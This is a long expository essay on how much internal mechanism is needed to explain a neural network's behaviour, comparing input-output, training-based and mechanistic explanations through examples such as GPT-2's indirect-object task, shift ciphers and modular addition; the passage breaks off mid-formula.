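# How much internal mechanism is needed to explain what a neural network does

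## What does it mean to explain what a network does?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in many small steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that the function uses. The networks behind chatbots take a stretch of text and return a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. No programmer wrote the rule that leads from the text to the probabilities, so people have to look for an explanation of a given output afterwards. They can work from outside, changing the inputs or the training and recording how the outputs change, or they can look inside the network for the parts and operations that produce the outputs, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do.

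In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that mechanistic analysis supports the strongest claims about a model but is resource-intensive and often incomplete. They consider testing from outside essential for everyday work. There is therefore a practical reason to ask when an outside explanation is enough. Philosophers faced much the same choice earlier in explaining human behaviour, and the debate about networks borrows some of their vocabulary.

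### The network and its parts

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and heavily studied. It has about 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. An activation is the number, or list of numbers (a vector), that a part of the network produces on a particular input, so activations change with the prompt.

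Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: at each token it computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. The MLP transforms each position separately. Neither kind of part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later parts read. Leaving aside some rescaling, the sum at one position after the last layer is

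h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

where h₀ is the vector the model starts from, aₖ is what the attention heads of layer k add together, and mₖ is what that layer's MLP adds. A last step converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The additive form lets researchers ask how much each part contributed to the total, though a part's contribution also depends on what earlier parts wrote.

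A researcher with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, which are not hidden the way a living brain's activity is, but reading them does not yet explain what the model does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that writing out a language model as a single enormous composite function would not explain its behaviour in a specific context. It also rejects the remark that the model "just" predicts the next token or multiplies matrices as an explanation, since this only redescribes the behaviour. What counts as an explanation depends first on what one wants explained.

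### What there is to explain

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made this task, called indirect object identification, a standard test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested the model on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with randomly chosen names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%.

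The two figures correspond to different questions. One is why the model gave "Mary" the probability it did on this prompt. Answering it requires explaining why a name is likely here at all, as opposed to "the" or "him". The other is why the model favoured "Mary" over "John", and that explanation can leave out whatever raises both names equally. Wang and colleagues mostly study the second question. Their main measure is the difference between the two names' logits, which averages 3.56 and corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

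A capacity is the model's more general ability to supply the right name across thousands of sentences that may not have appeared in its training data. The behaviour to be explained is then a relation between inputs and outputs, and researchers have to find its boundaries by experiment. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" when "John and Mary" replaces "Mary and John" at the start of the sentence, so the capacity is not just picking whichever name came first.

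Errors can also form a pattern that needs explaining. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the same type, with eight different objects changing hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 7.5% of the sentences about the other seven objects. In four more random draws of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. These figures do not contradict the 99.3%, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name. A failure may therefore be the wrong name or no name at all. Earlier work had treated the eight objects as interchangeable, which they are not under this stricter scoring.

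### Persons and parts

Psychology has long had two ways of explaining what someone does. We can say that a woman snatches her hand from a stove because it hurts, or because signals from her skin activate certain nerves and then certain muscles. Daniel Dennett named this distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. Personal explanations are about people and what they feel and do, while sub-personal explanations are about "brains and events in the nervous system". Later writers used the two terms so loosely that some philosophers doubted the distinction was useful, and two of them have tried to repair it.

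*The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012) treats the distinction as one between two kinds of psychological explanation. A personal explanation is "horizontal" because it accounts for an event by citing earlier events, typically the beliefs and desires that led to an action. A subpersonal explanation is "vertical" because it accounts for a capacity by citing the components of whoever has it. Vertical explanation in psychology had looked suspect for two reasons. Saying that a part of the brain guesses or decides seemed a mistake, since only a whole person does such things. And if an inner decider explains a person's decisions, something must in turn explain the inner decider. Drayson's answer is functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler capacities of parts, and keeps breaking those down until what the parts do is simple enough to describe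 without psychological words.

Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, accepts much of this but objects to tying the personal/subpersonal distinction to the one between horizontal and vertical explanation. Suppose Paul can pick out flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and what they look like. This explanation is surely personal, yet it seems to cite what Paul knows while he has the ability rather than a series of earlier events. Cognitive scientists also often explain one process inside the head by an earlier one, and such an explanation is horizontal but surely subpersonal. Dänzer also objects that Drayson leaves out plain neuroscience, which Dennett had included.

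Dänzer proposes sorting claims by their overt subject. A claim is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that anyone who fully understands the claim can see what it is about. This sorting takes no side on whether having a belief simply *is* having a certain internal organisation, as some philosophers hold. Even if they are right, nobody learns this just by understanding the sentence "Paul believes that snow is white". Drayson and Dänzer agree that the distinction applies first to explanations and descriptions, not to two sorts of thing in the world. The same inner state could fit both kinds of description.

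Dänzer's version suits networks better. Much work on networks traces how activations in one layer affect activations in a later layer, and such a sequence would belong on neither side in Drayson's account.

### Three kinds of explanation for a network

The subpersonal half of the distinction carries over to networks with little trouble, since it needs only a system with parts. Drayson's own illustrations of functional analysis include a car's fuel injection and a cow's digestion, and nobody takes either for a person. The personal half needs adapting. Its counterpart is a whole-system explanation, one that ascribes states such as beliefs or goals to the model as a whole. To classify an explanation this way is not to endorse it. As Dänzer remarks, a claim can be about Pegasus although there is no Pegasus, and in the same way a claim can be about a model's beliefs whether or not the model has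 any. (Dennett's later idea of the intentional stance is one view of when such talk is justified.)

An input-output explanation cites only inputs, outputs and the dependence between them, so it fits under neither heading. In the running example, it might be that the model continues with "Mary" because "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, and in sentences like this the model favours the name that has not been repeated. A whole-system explanation of the same output would be that the model takes John to be the giver and expects him to give the drink to someone else. A subpersonal explanation would cite attention heads. According to Wang and colleagues, some of these heads copy the unrepeated name to the end of the sentence as part of a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections responsible for the behaviour.

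All three kinds of explanation could be true of the same output, and a single sentence can combine them, for instance by saying which activations realise the model's supposed belief about John. Wording alone doesn't determine which kind an explanation is. When researchers say that a head "attends" to a name or "inhibits" another head, their claims count as subpersonal because they are about a part of the network, even though the verbs sound mental.

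### Changing one thing at a time

An explanation of what a network does may fit every observation and still be false. For example, a researcher can train a second, small program to read some fact off a network's activations. Success shows that the information is present there, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which would hardly prove that the pond represents the word.

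The usual way to tell a variable's effects apart from mere correlation is to intervene, which means changing that variable from outside. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, built an account of causation on this idea. In Millière and Buckner's summary, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. On Woodward's view, an explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions, and the more of them it answers correctly, the more it explains.

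Some of those questions concern the input, such as what the network would output if Mary had done the giving. The rule about repeated names gives the answer "John", and anyone can check it by typing in the new sentence. Others concern the network's internals, such as what would happen if a particular attention head had added nothing to the running sum. Changing the prompt can't isolate that effect. Woodward's account does not by itself favour either kind of question. Swapping two names in a prompt is as good an intervention as switching off a head, and learning its result is as much a piece of causal knowledge. Anyone who argues that an explanation must include the parts has to show that somebody asking about the phenomenon needs answers to the internal questions too.

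Researchers commonly use two kinds of intervention on a network's internals. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value it had on another input. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and replaces a part's activation in one run with its activation from the other.

The replacement value affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on an activation's usual average. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the information about which name occurs twice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends patching between two prompts, in part because this tends to keep the network closer to states it reaches in ordinary use. Papers also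 define patching differently. That guide counts ablation with zeros or averages as a form of patching, while *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, distinguishes ablation, which shows how important a component is, from patching, which shows how components affect one another.

The sentences about keys show what an intervention can add. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched the activations for features, patterns taken to stand for some property of the input, that were stronger when the model failed. The best match in their main run was a feature with the automatic label "cryptographic keys", whose average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. One possible explanation is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys, and that this interferes with the task. They then ablated the feature on the 45 sentences about keys. Accuracy should have risen if the feature was responsible,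 but the number of right answers fell from three to two. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude only that this one feature, at this one layer, does not account for the failures. Several features together might account for them, or something earlier in the network might. The input-output statement, that the model usually fails when the object is "the keys", held up in all five of their runs, but it doesn't explain why that object makes such a difference.

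### Causes before and parts within

We can explain something by what happened before it or by what it is made of. In Drayson's example of a broken window, a thrown stone explains why the window broke when it did, and the molecular structure of the glass explains why it shatters the way it does. She relates this contrast to the philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1984 distinction between explaining a phenomenon by the causes leading up to it (etiological explanation) and explaining it by what makes it up (constitutive explanation).

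The etiological explanation of the single output "Mary" includes the prompt and the earlier training that set the weights. The constitutive explanation of the network's capacity to supply the right name cites a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they are responsible for that capacity.

In a network, it is easy to confuse the causes of an output with the parts of the mechanism that produces it, because the parts also act in sequence. An attention head in the tenth layer produces its activation before the model produces the word "Mary", and changing that activation can change the word, so the head's activity is an earlier cause of the word. But the same activity is part of the model's whole performance, from reading the prompt to giving the answer, rather than something that precedes it. If switching off the head changes the output, that shows the head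 affects the output. It may not show that the head belongs to the mechanism, since a system can depend on something that plays no part in how it does the task, as a computer depends on its power supply.

Every output of GPT-2 small comes from its weights and activations, so there is always some true account of how they produced it. The dispute is over when an explanation is incomplete without that account. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and four are at issue here: a single output, one output rather than another, a general capacity, and a pattern of errors. The question is which of these require an explanation that cites the network's parts.

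## What can be explained from inputs, outputs and training alone?

If changing a prompt is as good an intervention as switching off an attention head, many explanations may not need to refer to a network's internal parts. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) count both as causal interventions and defend experiments with prompts as a science in their own right. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that scores best, from what they call prompt science, which uses prompts to test falsifiable claims. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

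Language models are convenient subjects for these experiments. A researcher can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, changing one word each time, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. But it is hard to change only one thing. A rare word may also be longer or split into more tokens, so a careful researcher has to keep length fixed while varying rarity. Experiments inside a network have the same problem, as Wang and colleagues found when they had to choose a replacement for an activation.

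### Complexity and explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that even a network with millions of weights can be explained. They apply four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained the network on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories.

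On the deductive account, an explanation is a sound argument with at least one law, or something like a law, among its premises. For a single mammogram, the premises would be the network's connections and weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable category, and the classification follows from these. On the statistical account, an explanation makes the result probable, so the training procedure and training images can explain why the network's classifications tend to be accurate. Salmon's causal account requires the processes and interactions that led to the result, which here are the signals passing between the network's nodes. The mechanistic account requires parts and their activities, which Erasmus and colleagues allow to be described at several levels, from the hardware up to a coarse picture that shows only inputs and outputs.

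Adding detail does not stop any of these from being an explanation. An argument with a million premises can be as valid as one with two, but it is harder to understand because nobody can take in a million premises. Erasmus and colleagues think that people who call networks unexplainable have confused explanation with understanding.

This gives less support than it first appears to for explaining a network without looking inside it. The deductive and causal explanations both cite the network's internals. The statistical one doesn't, but it explains the network's general accuracy and leaves open why this particular mammogram was classified as dense. The coarse input-output description hardly looks like a mechanism, because it has no separate parts to organise. Millière and Buckner also deny that writing out a model's whole function explains its behaviour in a specific context, whereas Erasmus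 and colleagues would call it an explanation, though one that is hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues deliberately set aside whether an explanation is deep or satisfying, which they see as a pragmatic extra in Woodward's account. Their argument shows that complexity doesn't prevent explanation, but it doesn't settle which explanation a given question calls for. If the aim is understanding, a short account based on inputs, outputs and training may be more useful than a complete description of the internals.

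### Dividing an output among the inputs

Most inputs have many parts, and people often want to know which of them mattered. One popular method uses the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In this use the parts of the input are the players. The method needs a baseline, which is an input that counts as neutral. For any set S of input parts, let v(S) be the network's output when the parts in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n parts in total, the share of part i is

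φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change in output when part i switches from its baseline value to its actual one. The first bracket is a weight. An equivalent recipe is to switch the parts over one at a time in a random order and record how far the output moves when i switches. The share φᵢ is the average of that movement over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

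A function called XOR shows how this can mislead. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Take the actual input to be (1,1) and the baseline to be (0,0). Then v of the empty set is 0, v({1}) is 1, v({2}) is 1, and v({1,2}) is 0 again. There are two possible orders, so each has weight ½:

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = 0

By symmetry, φ₂ is also 0. Yet changing either of the two 1s to 0 turns the output from 0 to 1, so a share of zero doesn't mean that the input made no difference. The first input raises the output when it switches first and lowers it when it switches second, and these effects average to zero. The shares also depend on the baseline. With (0,1) as the baseline, the first input's share is −1 and the second's is 0.

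XOR can be explained without opening the network. The function has only four possible inputs, so four queries produce its complete table, which answers every question about how the output depends on the inputs. The Shapley values left out some of this information. In practice, complete tables are too large to collect, since a system with just 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Some summary is then necessary, and a summary that suits a question about average contributions may mislead readers about what would happen if a single input changed.

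### The nearest input with a different result

A counterfactual explanation answers that last kind of question directly by giving a change to the input that would have led to a different output, as in "if your income had been higher, the bank would have granted the loan". For XOR at (1,1), one such explanation is that the output would have been 1 if the first input had been 0, which is true but isn't apparent from the Shapley values.

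Suppose a bank's network behaves as if it approves a loan whenever the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least 20, in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 14, so the bank refuses her. She would have been approved with an income of 36 or a debt of 5, with the other figure unchanged. An auditor can find both facts by querying the network, without knowing the rule or seeing the weights. The usual procedure is to search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, which requires a way to compare changes of different kinds. Whether 6,000 more in income is a smaller change than 3,000 less in debt depends on the applicant's circumstances and can't be determined from the network.

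These explanations are narrow. The claim about income assumes that the other inputs stay the same. If the applicant raises her income by changing jobs, and the network also uses her time with her current employer, the bank may still refuse her. The explanation also covers only one applicant and does not give the network's general rule. Still, she has learned why the bank refused her when it would have accepted someone with a slightly higher income, and a diagram of the network's layers would not improve that answer.

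### Explaining a network by how it was made

Varying the inputs shows what a network's output depends on, but not why the network came to depend on those things. To explain that, we can look at how the network was trained, still without examining its internal parts. Salmon calls this kind of explanation etiological.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the best available understanding of a network comes from how it is trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. People who work with such networks understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording concede that neither they nor anyone they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

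They think this may be more than a temporary gap. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and any small set of rules would leave out a lot of information. Recognising everyday things is probably even harder to reduce to a few rules. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and no single principle implies all such facts. A network that does well in a complicated world has to store much of that complexity. The architecture, the objective (the measure of error that training reduces), the learning rule and the optimisation method can be stated briefly, but the training data can only be referred to, not summarised.

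The data are the weak point, because the same code trained on different pictures produces a network that does different things. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson objects more generally that explanations are of phenomena, so "the network" is not yet something to explain. Thompson also argues that Lillicrap and Kording's demand for compactness concerns whether people find a theory intelligible, which depends on their skills and tools, while the true explanation of a phenomenon may be complicated. This objection seems right. The 2019 concession is also dated, since Wang and colleagues have now given a partial account of how GPT-2 small picks out the right name. But their account covers one capacity of one small model, so it does not affect the argument about describing a whole network compactly.

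### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

An account of training is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody would otherwise expect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, so the paper predicted that they would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It also predicted that they would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even when the task had only one correct answer, regardless of how probable that text was.

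Their argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a trained model estimates that factor imperfectly and gives wrong messages some probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor is 0.9 for the right message and 0.1 for a wrong one, and that the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying each message's first factor by its relative frequency gives 0.9 for the right message and 2 for the wrong one, so the model would favor the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim that because the problem has this form, a system trained to solve it should be biased toward common messages. They do not claim that the models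 compute the two factors.

One of their eleven tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The version with 13 places, rot-13, is common in online forums. The researchers used ordinary sentences from a news site, versions with some words replaced by unlikely words of the same length, and scrambled versions of those. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was scrambled. They also tried all 25 possible shifts on the ordinary sentences, each time telling the model which shift to use and giving an example. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the common ones in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of one and 76% on a shift of three, but only 2% on a shift of two, and it scored below 3% on all the other uncommon shifts. Some of its wrong answers were fluent sentences.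 With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded the cipher text for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, so task frequency can explain the contrast between them, but difficulty cannot. In sorting, web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, where ascending and descending order come up about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

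This evidence has two gaps. First, McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text instead of OpenAI's training data. In the collection they used for ciphers, rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three. They could only suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents. Second, and more seriously for an interventionist, the experiments varied the prompts but not the training. A direct test would train two models that differed only in how many examples of a shift of two their training text contained. The match between frequency and accuracy across many tasks is good but correlational evidence that training explains the errors.

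Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also take this approach in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They recommend starting with the training objective because people wrote it down, so it is one of the few well-understood things about these systems. Their examples include a counting task in which GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters but 17% of the time when it had 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. They also use the objective to identify behavior it can't explain. If a model departs from the ideal solution to its training problem, explaining the departure may require an account of its algorithm or circuits.

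Models that are also trained to reason are a harder test of this approach. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which works through a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. On the shift cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. Task frequency had a much weaker effect. GPT-4 had scored only 3% at making acronyms from the second letter of each word, while o1 scored 99.9%. A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder, for instance by using only words that begin with "i" in a sorting task.

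McCoy and colleagues read these results as support, since OpenAI had trained o1 to reason and had probably also trained it to predict text. The support is rather weak, because an account in which reasoning training helps and next-word training hurts, by unspecified amounts, fits almost any mixture of improvement and remaining error. The figures are also old, and current models may well decode these ciphers without trouble. That would leave less for the original claim to explain but would not refute it, since the claim was only that improbable cases are harder for a model that makes some errors.

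### Why an output occurs and how

The training account gives a reason why improbable answers are harder for o1, but it does not explain how the difficulty arises. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability might bias the text o1 generates as it reasons, or might bias its choice between several lines of reasoning. The accuracy figures fit either suggestion, and users could see how many reasoning tokens o1 produced but not what they contained.

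Defenders of mechanistic work often make the general objection that no amount of data about inputs and outputs can tell us how a model does what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports this objection as a common motive for the field. Many different algorithms can perform the same task, so a model's success does not reveal which one it uses. Even two networks that behave alike can work differently inside.

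These explanations don't say how the network computes its output, but often nobody has asked that. A loan applicant wants to know what she would have to change to be approved. Someone deciding whether to rely on GPT-4 to count the letters in a list needs to know that it is less accurate when the correct count is a number that is uncommon in its training text, so they can expect the same trouble with other uncommon numbers. Neither person needs a circuit diagram to answer their question. Their explanations are incomplete only in the sense that one could ask a further question, which is true of every explanation, including one that lists all the attention heads.

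The failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in GPT-2 small, on sentences about "the keys", may be a case of looking inside the model too soon. Ablating the feature labelled "cryptographic keys" did not repair them. A simpler conjecture is that the model learned from ordinary text that "the keys to" is often followed by "the car" or "the house". If so, the model's first word in the failed cases should usually be "the" instead of the wrong person's name, and rewording the sentences so that "to" no longer follows "the keys" should remove most of the failures. Both predictions could be false, but testing them takes a few hundred prompts and no access to the activations. If both held, the conjecture would explain why the keys differ from the other objects, though not which heads and layers are involved.

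### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Researchers looking for mechanisms still need behavioural work. Williams and colleagues, who argue for better mechanistic research, call the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. The search for a mechanism normally starts with a phenomenon, and researchers have to discover that phenomenon and find its limits before they can say what the mechanism is for. Holtzman and Tan give the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after its earlier occurrence. Researchers characterised these heads only after others had observed that such models copy. Holtzman and Tan go further and say that interpretability research has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already had. This is a polemical claim in a position paper, and it would need a proper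 survey of the field to support it.

Behaviour also limits what the mechanism could be. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms tend to fail in different places. For example, the obvious algorithm for decoding a shift cipher counts back a given number of letters, and it works equally well for any number. If GPT-4 had reliably used that algorithm, it would have decoded a shift of two about as well as a shift of three. It scored 2% and 76% respectively, which rules this out without examining its weights. At least two explanations remain. The model may have learned a separate table of letters for each common shift, or it may have had a general procedure for shifting letters that worked only when the prompt resembled familiar examples.

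## What is missed when two networks behave alike but work differently?

GPT-4's scores on shift ciphers left at least two possible mechanisms, and a few more prompts might be enough to distinguish them. But two systems can compute the same input-output function in different ways. Because they give the same output for every input, no prompt can distinguish them. Defenders of mechanistic explanation build an argument on this possibility. Any description of that function is equally true of both systems, so it doesn't explain how either one works.

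The argument is valid, but the loan applicant's case showed that not everyone needs to know how a system works. An input-output explanation misses something only when someone needs that knowledge, or wants to know something else that depends on how the system works.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every sensible typed conversation up to a fixed length, say an hour, and store the list in a machine. Each time a tester types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and returns its next line. The machine would converse sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly.

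Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be far too long. Block accepted that, since a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for possible machines as well as actual ones. But the size of the list matters for explaining real networks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights. We therefore know, without looking at the weights, that it can't be storing a separate answer to each prompt. A network could use a lookup table only for small tasks, or for the common cases within a large one.

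### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is the addition we do on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the same general type of network as GPT-2, to do this addition on a clock with 59 hours. A table of all the sums would have only 3,481 entries, but they report that many of the networks learned one of two geometrical methods instead of memorizing it.

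Both methods begin by placing each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that the network learns during training. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, and other values of k space them differently.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network that stores points instead of angles can do this with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but it then has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs. The attention mechanism makes such multiplication possible. The logit for each candidate answer c is then

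Q(clock) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer.

The "pizza" algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The midpoint between 11 and 2 lies further out in the same direction, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 o'clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle gives 30° from either end of the line, and the network can approximate this step with absolute values, which are easy for its MLP to compute. The logit is

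Q(pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The method's weakness is the extra factor, which measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish the two pairs, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

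The method a network learned seemed to depend on its design. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while networks with attention fixed at a constant value tended to learn the pizza method. After the researchers isolated the circles in one constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

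The two formulas give the same answer except where the extra factor is zero, but they score it differently. The pizza formula's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, unlike the clock formula's. Whether the networks share an input-output function therefore depends on what counts as the output. An observer couldn't tell the networks apart from their answers alone, but might from their probabilities, without examining any neurons. Much of what people call hidden in a network's mechanism would be visible to anyone who recorded more than its top answer.

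### A dispute about the clock

Two later papers, with some of the same authors, deny that these networks work in different ways. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe one general method and present the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry it out. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a group, and only one number is in both groups. In the networks, a neuron responds to numbers that are near one another on one of the circles, which also narrows the answer to a group. Several circles together leave a single answer.

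In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. If the clock network added angles, these inputs should lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), in a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

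This is good evidence against the original story because it comes from the original networks, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs, and the networks scored 0.85 and 0.17. Whether such a difference means they use different algorithms depends on how coarsely one describes algorithms.

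The argument that two networks can behave alike but work differently holds despite the dispute, because it requires only that one function can be computed in two ways. A stored table and the pizza formula show this. The dispute does remove a favourite example of networks that *learn* different methods. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks that examining a network's internals settles how it works, because both groups had complete access to the same small models and drew opposite conclusions.

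### Counting the parts that carry an answer

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that doesn't depend on naming the algorithm. They trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its hidden units. After each bit of a six-bit sequence, the networks had to say whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Only 64 such sequences exist, so the networks gave the same answers to every input of that length.

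The researchers then used activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention. They ran a network on two different three-bit beginnings, copied the activations of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and fed the network three more bits. The patch succeeded if the output was the one the network would give for the second beginning followed by those three bits. They computed the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks, and four units in one network.

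They repeated the experiment on the task with Mary and John, patching the outputs of attention heads at the last token. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass 90%, while five models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random starting points, each needed two. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

These counts depend on the threshold. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small barely qualified, succeeding 90.5% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, two of the other five models need three, and the remaining three still need two. A different count also doesn't prove a different algorithm, since one network may spread the same information over more units. The experiment does show that equally accurate networks can depend on their parts in different ways, and that a network's accuracy doesn't show how it depends on its own.

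### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of trials that a claim about mechanism requires. Take the claim that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. Let α be the risk we accept of asserting the claim when it is false, such as 0.05. Any procedure that respects this risk, and that is sure to assert the claim eventually if it is true, needs on average at least

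log(1/α) / D*

trials. Here D* measures how well the available experiments can separate the actual mechanism from the closest rival mechanism that would make the claim false. Its definition is

D* = max over w of [ inf over rivals of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

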